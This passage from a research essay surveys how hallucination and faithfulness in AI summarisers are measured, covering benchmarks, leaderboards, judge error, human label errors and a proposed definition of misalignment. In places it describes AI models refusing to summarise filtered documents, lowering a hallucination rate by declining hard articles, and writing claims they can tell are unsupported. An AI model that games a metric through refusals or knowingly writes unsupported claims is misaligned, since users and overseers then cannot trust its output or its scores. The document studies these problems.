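The problem is clearest in benchmarks with no source text. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you wake a sleepwalker, and OpenAI's SimpleQA contains short factual questions. A model without tools has to answer both from memory, but one with a search tool could look up many of the answers. According to *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study of hallucination benchmarks, about 80% of SimpleQA's questions come from Wikipedia.

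FACTOR looks more like a choice test of summaries. In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023), Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues took true sentences from a corpus such as Wikipedia and used a language model to write similar false ones. The tested model receives the text before the sentence and passes if it gives the true sentence a higher likelihood than the false ones. The false sentences resemble spliced summaries, but the preceding text usually does not contain the fact in question, so the model has to have learned it already. Scores rose with model size and rose further when the researchers added retrieved documents, as expected of a test of knowledge.

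Bang and colleagues judge factuality by comparing the output with established fact, and hallucination by comparing it with the model's training data and input. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. After the Paris games this is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. In another, a document puts the 2024 games in Cape Town, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but they count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

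Their terms differ from those used in summarisation research. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic if it contradicts the input or is not supported by it. By that definition, the flood damage in option C and the remark about Belfast in option D are both intrinsic.

They argue that TruthfulQA is a factuality benchmark, partly because many of the errors it detects are falsehoods that models learned from their training data. They also found faults in the test when they ran Llama 3.1 405B on it. Under the usual method, which scores answers by total log-probability, more than 200 answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. One likely cause is tone, since an answer written in the model's usual style gets a higher probability whether or not it is true. FIB had a similar problem with machine-written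 text.

Some of TruthfulQA's official answers are also doubtful or out of date. One is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, although Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the benchmark came out. For some questions, "I have no comment" counts as correct. Bang and colleagues say the test is now saturated because its questions have entered training data.

To limit such leakage, they built a test whose questions change every time it is run. Their program selects 5,000 Wikipedia pages, and a language model writes a question and answer from a section of each. The results were stable, with an average standard deviation of less than 1.01 percentage points over three runs. In a checked sample, 97.2% of the generated answers were correct. GPT-4o answered 52.6% of the questions correctly.

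New questions prevent a model from memorising the answer key, but the facts still come from Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted questions that the training data could answer. A test of summaries needs new documents as well. They did not regenerate their tests of faithfulness to a supplied text, because a language model that produces or checks the answers may itself misread the text. Splicing partly avoids this problem, since the experimenter knows which words are wrong, though someone still has to check the correct summary.

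### How a summariser can know the answer

A model may have seen the article in training, especially if it comes from XSum or CNN/DailyMail. Bang and colleagues note that developers' training data probably includes many widely used benchmarks despite efforts to keep them out. A model that has memorised an article can reject a wrong date even when the article is not in its prompt.

The model may also have seen the reference summary in training. Under likelihood scoring, it would give a memorised sentence a high probability because of the exact wording. This raises the model's score if the correct option is the unedited reference. However, FIB's correct XSum summaries are mostly edited references, so a model that had memorised the originals would tend to prefer the unsupported version, which would lower its score.

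Retrieval can have the same effect as memory. An XSum reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article, so a search for a phrase from the article could return the reference itself. The experimenter should turn off search tools and check the logs to confirm that the model did not call any.

Finally, a model can find a splice implausible without having seen the article. For example, a random name swap may put a football club in charge of a hospital. Turning off search or using a recent article does not help here, because the model needs only general knowledge about hospitals to spot the splice.

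### The no-source baseline

An experimenter can measure the combined effect of memory and plausibility by running the same choice test on the same model without the source, which gives a no-source baseline. The options, their order, the instructions and the scoring method stay the same. This resembles an options-only check, but it always uses the model under test, and the experimenter reports the result beside that model's main score. If the main test allows search tools, the baseline should too, so that it includes what the model can find online.

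With likelihood scoring, the baseline requires no extra scoring if PMI has already been calculated, because that calculation includes each option's log-probability without the source. The experimenter only has to check which option has the higher one.

These invented scores from a test with two options show how to interpret the gap:

| Model | Without the source | With the source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
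| P | 52% | 90% | 38 points |
| Q | 85% | 92% | 7 points |
| R | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

Model P was close to chance without the source, so the source must account for nearly all of its success. Model Q has the highest score but provides weaker evidence of using the source. It could have gained at most 15 points from the source, and it gained seven. The test was too easy without the source to show whether Model Q took every answer from it or only a few. Model R's total score shows no sign that the source helped, but the source may have corrected some answers and spoiled as many others.

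The experimenter should compare results item by item as well as overall. The clearest evidence that the model is using the source comes from items it gets wrong without the source and right with it. Some of these will be lucky guesses, so repeating the no-source baseline with the options in different orders gives a better idea of which items the model can reliably answer on its own.

A model can choose correctly even when the source weakens its preference for the correct option. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, "March" was 100 times as likely as "2029" without the news item but only 30 times as likely with it. The model chooses correctly both times, so the pair counts as a success in the final score even though it provides no evidence that the source was needed.

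In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) applied a similar idea to questions about news events. They first asked each model to answer without a passage or abstain, then gave it the question with a passage. Without the passage, the five models tested on events before their training cutoffs (the dates at which their training data ends) answered between 41% and 78% of the questions correctly. For events after the cutoffs, the six models tested answered between 1.3% and 10.0% correctly. Comparable figures for a choice test would be higher, because a model has a 50% chance of picking the right summary from a pair by guessing.

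### FHSumBench and true additions

A true addition such as option D helps separate what a model knows from what the source supports, because knowing geography does not help the model reject it. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built FHSumBench, a benchmark with 501 such cases, because existing collections had too few. After they removed items with inconsistent labels from the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues, 92% of the remaining items were false hallucinations.

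They began with summaries from two annotated collections, XEnt and FactCollect, which draw on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They took the FactCollect summaries labelled correct and edited summaries from XEnt to remove the words that annotators had marked as false hallucinations. As described, that deletion would leave true but unsupported details, so some of the "correct" summaries may not be strictly faithful.

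Software then found the names in each summary and looked up short descriptions of them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It made true additions by attaching the right description to a name, as in "Scotland, home nation of the United Kingdom", and false ones by attaching a random description of something else. In the paper's example, Belfast becomes either "a city of the United Kingdom" or "a city in America".

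| Type | Summaries | Average length | Average addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| True description added | 501 | 29 words | 6 words |
| Unrelated description added | 410 | 27 words | 4 words |
| Nothing added | 425 | 20 words | None |

The three types are fairly balanced, but they differ in length, and every addition has the same grammatical form. Qi, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained on such data could learn the form instead of the task. The method also assumes that the article does not already contain the added description. If an article about Scotland mentioned that Scotland was part of the United Kingdom, the "unsupported" addition would be faithful.

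FHSumBench is a labelling task, not a choice test. The judge, a language model, receives an article and one summary, and answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the summary is faithful to the article and whether it is factual. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, with several kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of summaries that some of these judges labelled correctly:

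| Judge | True addition | False addition | Nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40.9 | 79.0 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.4 | 94.2 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 94.9 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 21.8 | 94.4 | 73.4 |

The larger models caught nearly all the false additions but missed most of the true ones. Catching the false additions is weak evidence that they checked the article, because anyone who knows where Belfast is can reject "a city in America" without reading the article. Greater size did not solve the problem of missed true additions, as Qwen2.5 14B recognised more than twice as many of them as the 72-billion-parameter version.

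The paper's overall averages understate how well the judges did. GPT-4o's published average recall of 46.5% is the sum of its three class accuracies divided by four, probably because the average included an empty fourth class, summaries that are faithful but false. The figure for random labelling, 31.8%, is an average over three classes. Averaged the same way, GPT-4o's recall would be 62.0%.

The researchers examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes on true additions when it reasoned step by step. In 63.3% of them, GPT-4o labelled the summary free of hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed the added words were faithful. In the Scotland example, it called the added phrase factual but irrelevant in its written reasoning, then labelled the summary faithful. In another 30%, it labelled the true addition false for lack of evidence. The rest were slips in reasoning,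 such as noticing the unsupported words and then giving the wrong final label.

Adding information about the named people and places to the prompt made this worse, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy on true additions from 40.5% to 25.0%. Its accuracy was 43.9% with a different method, which first looked for each claim in the article and then searched the outside information for any that were missing. The comparison suggests that a judge needs to check the source separately, before considering whether a claim is true.

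All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The data would also make a useful choice test if an experimenter paired each correct summary with its true addition and evened out the lengths, because knowing the facts would then give no advantage.

### When memory overrides the text

Knowledge can also lead a model to the wrong answer. An early example is Memo Trap, a winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest in 2022 and 2023 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Memo Trap asks a model to complete a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar way. For example, the prompt asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", although the usual saying ends in "fonder". McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues reported in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that larger models tended to choose the familiar ending more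 often. Memo Trap contains no document to summarise, but it shows that a model can have the answer in its prompt and still repeat a memorised phrase.

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) tested the same conflict with whole documents. For about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions, they used a language model to write long passages supporting a wrong answer, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. The prompt told models to use only the information in the passage. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With these passages, it gave the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample of the questions.

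The two GPT-4o figures use different answer keys, so the 49-point gap between them does not measure a drop in one ability. Without a passage, GPT-4o chose the planted answer at most 3.7% of the time. The altered passages raised that figure by at least 44 points, but GPT-4o still relied on memory or common sense about half the time.

More capable models often did worse on FaithEval. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores of 75.7% for the small Phi-3-mini, 68.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 55.2% for Llama 3.1 70B and 41.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception at 73.9%. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise report that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to a supplied text.

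The difficulty had not disappeared by 2026. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* includes questions with both an accurate passage and an altered one, and tells 39 models to answer only from what they receive. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of them:

| Model | Accurate passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 89.6 | 54.2 |

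The last figure is the highest that any of the 39 models achieved on the altered passages. Flaws in the passages could partly explain this low ceiling, for instance if some still contained traces of the original fact. But memory clearly played a part in the models' answers. When the researchers removed the key information from a passage, every model still sometimes gave the true answer instead of responding that the passage did not contain it. In most model families, larger models did this more often.

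How absurd the alteration is also matters. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4, passages supporting false answers to questions that all five could answer correctly from memory. The models adopted the false answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval. A model can easily reject the claim that wood is magnetic, but a plausible error about psychology is harder to spot. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict between the passage and the model's memory. The prompt, as the researchers describe it, asked for a short justification and an answer. This is looser than FaithEval's instruction to use only the passage, so the results show which source the models rely on by default.

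Lai and Huang provide further evidence that models resist a misleading passage because of what they already know. When the prompt allowed GPT-5.1 to use both its knowledge and the passage, it repeated the passage's false answer 42.7% of the time for events before its cutoff and 92.0% of the time for later events. The two sets of events differ in other ways, but a 49-point gap is hard to explain by topic alone.

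The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Instructing o4-mini to check the passage but treat it as the main basis for its answer raised its rate of adopting false answers about older events from 33.9% to 87.0%. Lai and Huang count these answers as errors because they always take the true answer as correct, but they would count as successes under FaithEval. They would also be successes in a test of summaries, so the prompt should explicitly give the source priority even where it seems wrong.

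Memory interferes much less when a model only has to restate facts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some lists were true, some had real names and dates swapped, and some used invented names. On a 1-to-5 faithfulness scale, sentences from altered facts scored only 0.05 lower than sentences from true facts, and sentences from invented facts scored 0.03 lower. With a less reliable automatic judge, the difference for altered facts was 0.18, so the choice of judge could have changed the conclusion.

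The models may not have noticed many of the alterations. When asked to sort the lists into true, altered and invented, the best model was right 54.2% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. But some errors did come from memory. Given a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the actual year, 1620.

A model is more likely to answer from memory when asked about a well-known fact than when given a list of facts to restate. Summarising an article is probably closer to restating a list, at least for short articles. If so, FaithEval's scores exaggerate how often memory would cause errors in a summary, but they still show that a model can choose a different answer from the one in its prompt.

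### New events, invented documents and altered sources

Using articles about events after the training cutoff is the easiest way to prevent a model from solving the test from memory. These articles are real, and an experimenter can collect them in large numbers. Their main drawback is that they soon go out of date, because a set that is new to one model may be in the training data of its successor. Lai and Huang therefore recommend adding new events regularly, keeping the old set for comparison, and reporting the two separately. A model with a search tool can also find recent articles. Some facts in a new article are old, such as the age of a building or the job of a long-serving minister, so splices should involve only new facts.

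Invented documents, like the library story, have no true version for a model to remember or look up. The experimenter should check that the invented names don't belong to anything real. Bang and colleagues did this with a web search when they invented businesses and products for another test. Invented documents take more work, and they may be simpler and tidier than real ones. They also become less useful once published, because they can then enter training data or search results. A model can still choose by plausibility, so each document needs a second version with the dates exchanged, as in the Winograd format.

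Altering a source to contradict the world is the most demanding test, because a model that answers from memory will choose the wrong option. It is also the easiest to build incorrectly. If an article mentions a date three times and the experimenter changes only two, the source supports both options. Ming and colleagues used a second language model to check that each altered passage supported the new answer and no other. In *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a program for swapping names in existing passages succeeded in only 56.7% of cases. An experimenter who relies on such a program therefore needs to start with nearly twice as many passages as the finished test will contain.

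A test that uses altered sources can also measure something other than invention. A model that refuses to repeat an obvious error may be trying to protect the user, which would be welcome in many uses. The experimenter can reduce this problem by making small, plausible changes and by letting the model comment on an apparent error as well as name the summary that the source supports.

### Crossing support with truth

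An experimenter can vary separately whether the source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. Suppose the only information a source gives about the Titanic is that it was built in Belfast and sank in 1921. The ship was built in Belfast, but it sank in 1912.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | The Titanic was built in Belfast. | The Titanic sank in 1921. |
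| Not supported by the source | The Titanic sank in 1912. | The Titanic was built in Glasgow. |

Both claims in the upper row are correct answers in a test of faithfulness. Pairing each of them with each claim in the lower row gives four kinds of item. The next table shows how a model would score if it always followed the source, and how it would score if it ignored the source and always chose the true claim, guessing when both claims were true or both false:

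| Correct option | Contrast option | Follows the source | Follows memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Belfast | Built in Glasgow | 100% | 100% |
| Built in Belfast | Sank in 1912 | 100% | 50% |
| Sank in 1921 | Built in Glasgow | 100% | 50% |
| Sank in 1921 | Sank in 1912 | 100% | 0% |

Many tests of summaries consist mainly of items like Belfast against Glasgow, which both models always answer correctly. With equal numbers of all four kinds of item, the model that relies on memory averages 50%, the same as guessing.

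The sentences paired in the middle rows differ in subject as well as in whether the source supports them, so a model might prefer one because it seems more important. A better version would use the same sentence in both options and add a detail to one. Items in which everything is true could use FHSumBench's true additions.

Comparing the top and bottom rows gives a rough estimate of how often the model answers from memory. Suppose it follows the source on some items, follows memory on a share m, and guesses on the rest. When source and memory conflict instead of agreeing, the items answered from memory go from right to wrong and nothing else changes, so the score drops by m. If a model scores 96% where they agree and 80% where they conflict, it answered about 16% of items from memory. With 500 independent items of each kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 20%.

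The estimate assumes that the two kinds of item are equally difficult and that a false statement in the source does not change how the model behaves. If the model detects that the date 1921 is false, it may rely less on the whole document and more on memory than it normally would. The experimenter can test for this by including items about Belfast and Glasgow, some with the false date in the source and some without. If the false date lowers the score on those items, the model is reacting to the error, and the 16% estimate is probably too high for ordinary documents.

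## Whether choosing well predicts writing well

Most people who use a summarising model want it to write summaries, so a choice test matters to them only if a model that prefers correct summaries to spliced ones also writes correct summaries. There are good reasons to expect some connection, but nobody appears to have published a study that measures both abilities on summaries in the same models.

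### Why the two should go together

Likelihood scoring uses the same probabilities that the model uses to write. In the library story, the model gives "March" a probability of 0.6 and "2029" a probability of 0.02. This gap makes option A score higher than option B, and it also makes the model far more likely to write the correct date if its own sentence starts the same way.

The link between choosing well and writing well is weaker in prompted choice, where the model only has to output a letter. But it still has to work out which library closes in March, and a model that can't do that will have difficulty writing the sentence correctly except by copying.

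Research on training also gives some support. Ye and colleagues trained summarisers on pairs of similar summaries, and the models then wrote more faithfully, so changing a model's preferences can change its writing. This result doesn't show that the model with the better score on a choice test will write better, because training changes many probabilities at once and a test samples only a few.

### Why they can come apart

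A model can pass every item and still make mistakes when it writes, because a choice test records only which option the model ranked first. Software often picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.02 turns up about once in fifty times. Suppose a summary contains ten facts and the model has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong. Likelihood scoring would mark the model correct on all ten, but 18% of its summaries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Always taking the most probable token would prevent these errors.

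Choosing well would not prevent a model from starting a sentence badly. Options A and B have the same correct wording up to the date. A model writing by itself might begin "The council will close the Mill Road library because of", and since the news item gives no reason, almost anything it writes next will be invented. The mistake is writing "because of", and a choice between options A and C doesn't test for it, because the model can see from option A that the sentence can end after "March".

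The options may also omit the errors a model is likely to make. "March" and "2029" leave a probability of 0.38 for everything else, which could include "April". If the experimenter splices only dates and names, the test reveals little about a model that usually errs by merging two sentences badly. FIB's small summarisers had the most trouble with their own errors, and a test built from other systems' mistakes would not include those.

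Choosing between two nearly identical summaries is also easier than writing one, because the words that differ show the model where an error could be, a clue it doesn't have when it writes.

A model can also write faithful summaries but fail the choice test. For example, a model that confuses the two libraries could write "The council will close a library", which is faithful, and then fail on option B. When it writes, it can leave out a fact it might get wrong, but the choice test makes it pick an answer that depends on that fact.

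### An experiment that would measure both

Comparing published scores does not show whether choosing well predicts writing well. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how often they invent content in summaries, includes FLAN-T5, but only in a version smaller than any that FIB tested. Even if the two lists overlapped, a correlation between them would prove little, because newer and larger models tend to improve on many tests at once. A mathematics score might predict hallucination rates just as well.

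A proper experiment would use the same models and the same articles for both tasks:

1. Each model writes five summaries of each of 300 new articles.
2. Annotators check every sentence against the article and mark whatever it does not support.
3. An editor corrects each faulty sentence with the smallest possible change. The model that wrote the sentence then chooses between the two versions, in both orders.
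4. All the models take an ordinary choice test with spliced summaries of the same articles.

If scores on the ordinary test predict the error rates found in the annotation, and predict them better than a test of general ability does, then we can infer how well a model writes from how well it chooses, at least for models and articles like these.

Having a model choose between its own faulty sentence and a corrected version separately tests whether it could have recognised its mistake. Suppose 75 of a model's 1,500 summaries (5%) each contain one faulty sentence. If the model picks the correction in 60 of the 75 cases, whichever sentence is shown first, it could recognise 80% of its own errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 89%. Guessing would give 25%. The experimenter should also pair faithful sentences with versions containing equally small, harmless edits, to check whether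 the model picks edited text regardless of accuracy.

### How often models invent content when they write

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has published the best-known figures. For the first version of its leaderboard, it sent 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN/DailyMail, to each model and asked for a concise summary based only on the passage. Some models refused documents containing words that triggered content filters, which left 831 documents that every model had summarised. Vectara's detector, HHEM, is a trained model that scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

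By August 2025, five models had rates under 1%. AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B had the lowest, at 0.6%, and the others included Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%, OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.8% and Vectara's own Mockingbird-2-Echo at 0.9%. Vectara also ran the ranking and sold the detector used to score the models. There is no evidence that it favoured its own model, but it has an obvious commercial interest in customers trusting the detector.

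The order at the top of the leaderboard means very little. With 831 documents, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is less than one summary, and a rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. A longer summary also has more room for errors. Claude 4 Sonnet had a rate of 4.5% with summaries averaging 116 words, and Llama 3.3 70B had 4.0% with 85 words. Per hundred words, Claude's rate was lower (3.9% against 4.7%). This comparison is rough because the leaderboard counts a summary with three errors the same as a summary with one.

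Vectara replaced the test in late 2025, partly because so many models had similar scores near the top. The new collection has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are complex texts, such as a reference manual that explains which pins on a chip control how a device starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

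Rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. On the older articles, GPT-5 had scored 1.4% when set to reason at length and 4.9% with minimal reasoning, while Grok 4 had scored 4.8%. The figures show how much a rate depends on the documents, though these models are about a year old and their rates are not a guide to those of current models. In general, Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of long or complex articles.

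It is unclear why several of the strongest models did worse than a small one. They may connect facts more freely, which the new prompt forbids. It tells the model not to use its own knowledge and says "Do not infer." The usual definition of faithfulness allows inferences, so a faithful summary, such as the one that correctly counted three fugitives, could break the leaderboard's rule. It would be useful to know how often HHEM penalises such sentences. Reasoning can't simply be harmful, because GPT-5 did better with more of it on the older articles.

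Refusals also complicate the ranking, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining the hard articles. The new prompt gives the model a fixed sentence to use if it can't summarise a text, and these refusals don't count towards the rate. Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, and limited its list of the 25 best models to those that answered at least 95% of the time.

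FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, covers a wider range of writing. Its documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, or about 20,000 words, and its requests include summaries, rewriting, and questions and answers. In one, the model must say what a particular court concluded, using only a supplied legal text of about 1,600 tokens. Google DeepMind (2024) left out tasks that might need creativity, mathematics or complex reasoning, so that a low score would more likely reflect poor use of the document. Because the score covers several kinds of request, it isn't a hallucination rate for summaries and can't be compared directly with Vectara's.

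A second version followed in December 2025 in a set of four benchmarks. Google DeepMind (2025) put Kaggle, a data science platform, in charge of the private questions and testing the models. This is better than letting each developer report its own score, though Google owns both Kaggle and some of the models in the ranking.

### How much the rate depends on the judge

All these figures need a judge to decide which summaries are faithful, and a judge makes two kinds of mistake. Let r be the true share of summaries with a hallucination, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is then

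reported rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose 2% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, and the judge catches 80% of them but also flags 3% of the faithful ones. The reported hallucination rate is then 4.5%, and about two thirds of the flagged summaries are faithful. If a better model halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate only drops to 3.8%. As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the reported rate.

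The lowest scores on the older leaderboard mean that either the models hallucinated that rarely or the detector missed errors. False alarms can't explain these scores, because a detector that flags only 0.6% of a model's summaries can wrongly flag at most 0.6% of them.

A second leaderboard from the same company suggests that the detector missed some. Its judge is a language model that sees hallucinations people have already marked in other models' responses based on the same article. Models that appear on both lists have much higher rates under this judge:

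| Model | Older leaderboard, August 2025 | Judge with human-marked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.3% | 20.7% |

The two leaderboards also rank the models differently. DeepSeek-R1 is the worst of these seven on the older leaderboard and the second best under the other judge. If a judge made the same proportion of mistakes on every model's summaries, the gaps between models would shrink but their order would stay the same, so at least one of these judges may judge some models' writing more harshly than others'. The two leaderboards aren't directly comparable, though, because the second uses different articles and includes answers to questions as well as summaries.

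Detectors can perform poorly on hard cases. On FaithBench, a newer benchmark, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%, where guessing scores 50%. The benchmark contains summaries by ten models, in which people marked the exact words at fault. The annotators could also label a passage "questionable" or "benign", which let them record harmless additions, as option D might be.

That figure is weak evidence of how well detectors work on ordinary summaries, because the benchmark includes only cases on which detectors disagreed or failed. When detectors split evenly over a summary, half of them must be wrong, so selecting such cases leads to low scores. But when the best models make few obvious mistakes, a ranking has to depend on cases like these.

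### Errors in the human labels

Researchers usually check a detector against human labels, and two studies from 2026 found that those labels contain many errors of their own.

Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Most collections have a single human label for each summary, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether those labels follow the strict rule. They had five open models judge each sentence separately, then combined the judgments by taking either the minimum or the mean. A summary with one bad sentence out of three scores 0 under the minimum, which applies the strict rule, and 0.67 under the mean, which gives partial credit. If annotators apply the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum.

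They mostly correlated better with the mean. This held for all five models on two of the collections and for three of the five on the other two. The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five. The last two columns come from a second check, on summaries labelled "faithful" although all five models had flagged something in them. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of these from each collection.

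| Collection | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries disputed by all five models | Disputed sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail part | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact, other parts | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

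Careless judges could also explain the correlations, even if the annotators were strict, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues worked out how accurate the judges had to be to rule this out, then checked them against a person's labels for 492 sentences. All five were accurate enough, though Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on up to 29% of sentences, close to the limit of 32% on one collection.

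HaluEval is also weak evidence about annotators, despite having the largest gap. Its faithful summaries are CNN/DailyMail references and its unfaithful ones come from a model told to introduce errors, so the labels reflect how each summary was made, not a reader's overall impression. The 40% in the second row is better evidence of lenient human judgment. Nearly all the disputed sentences in HaluEval's supposedly correct summaries were unfaithful, and some were scraps of web page text that had got into the dataset. An experimenter who used those references unchecked in a choice test would mark models wrong for rejecting them.

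Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, took the more direct approach of rechecking disputed labels. They gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash 235 summaries from the QAGS-C collection and 1,600 from SummEval. Each model had to give a reason and quote the first unsupported words it found. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 41 summaries from QAGS-C and 242 from SummEval. Two people then judged all 41 and the first 100 of the 242.

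When both models disagreed with the original label, the new judges agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The share of QAGS-C summaries labelled hallucinated rose from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that the first annotators had missed errors more often than they had marked errors that weren't there.

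But the design favours the models. The two judges were authors of the paper, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. They worked from their own ideas of what a hallucination is. If they still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a vote that included the two models. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the models and the original label agreed, so any error they all missed stayed in the data. The study is good evidence that many of the disputed labels are doubtful, but the new accuracy figures are probably too high.

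Like Laban and colleagues' earlier check of AggreFact, both studies suggest that people reading quickly tend to accept a summary that is mostly correct. Hallucination rates based on a single overall label are therefore probably too low, and a detector can score well against such labels by being equally lenient. Marking each sentence separately should help, though Zhang and colleagues found the same leniency within sentences when they split them into smaller claims.

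### What a choice test gains and gives up

A choice test avoids most of these problems because the experimenter already knows where the error is. Someone still has to check the correct option, but only once for all the models tested, and a computer can then score a thousand choices in moments. In a test of free writing, each model produces new summaries that a person or program has to judge.

The experimenter chooses the errors in a choice test, so the test can only detect kinds of mistake that someone has thought to include. A leaderboard can also pick up unexpected ones, such as a new tendency to state guesses as facts, provided that the judge recognises them.

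Neither method penalises a summary for omitting something if what remains is faithful to the source. Option A leaves out Councillor Reyes's opposition, which might be the most important part of the story to some readers, but it counts as correct because it is faithful. A hallucination rate would also reward a model that wrote only "The council will close a library". An experimenter could build pairs in which one summary leaves out something essential, but these would test judgment about importance unless the omission made a statement false, as when a summary dropped "half of" from a figure about a company's income.

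Document length is a harder problem. FIB's XSum articles had to fit into 512 tokens, while the new leaderboard goes up to 32,000 tokens, and models make more mistakes on longer documents. Splicing a wrong date into the summary of a 20,000-word document is easy, but making sure that no passage supports that date takes much longer. A model choosing between two summaries can also search the document for the one date that differs, while a model writing a summary has to keep track of the whole document.

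### When a model knows better than it writes

A gap between choosing and writing matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their users want, because it separates two reasons for a bad summary. The model may be unable to tell that the source doesn't support a claim, or it may be able to tell and write the claim anyway. In the first case, a more capable model would probably do better. In the second, the model already has the ability but training has failed to make it use that ability when writing, so more capability may not help.

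One proposal for measuring alignment in language models turns this distinction into a definition. A model is misaligned on a task if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, and two further conditions hold:

- The model is capable of giving the preferred output.
- The model can distinguish situations in which the user wants that output from situations in which the user wants the other one.

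Its examples include a model that gives a wrong answer even though its behaviour in another context shows that it has the information to answer correctly. A choice test can serve as the other context. Suppose a model summarises the library story and writes that Mill Road will close in 2029, then picks option A over option B when given both. It evidently had enough information to get the date right.

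Picking option A doesn't quite meet the first condition, though, because the experimenter supplied the correct sentence. In a better test, the model writes ten drafts of its own, compares them and chooses one. If its choice is regularly faithful when its first draft isn't, the model can produce what the user wants without help. Under the proposal, other evidence of capability also counts, such as better results from rewording the prompt without adding information about the task, or from further training on a small amount of data.

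The second condition concerns what the user wants, which is different from what the source supports. An experimenter could test it by offering options A and D with two different instructions, one asking for a summary based strictly on the news item and the other for helpful background for readers abroad. A model that picks A under the first instruction and D under the second can tell the two requests apart. If it then adds the remark about Belfast when writing its own summary under the strict instruction, it meets the definition.

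This notion of misalignment is broad enough to include the model that writes "2029" once in fifty attempts because of how software samples its tokens, though nobody would say that such a model is pursuing a goal of its own. According to the proposal, a good result is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding dangerous misalignment in future systems, and the measure probably wouldn't require any progress on detecting deception.

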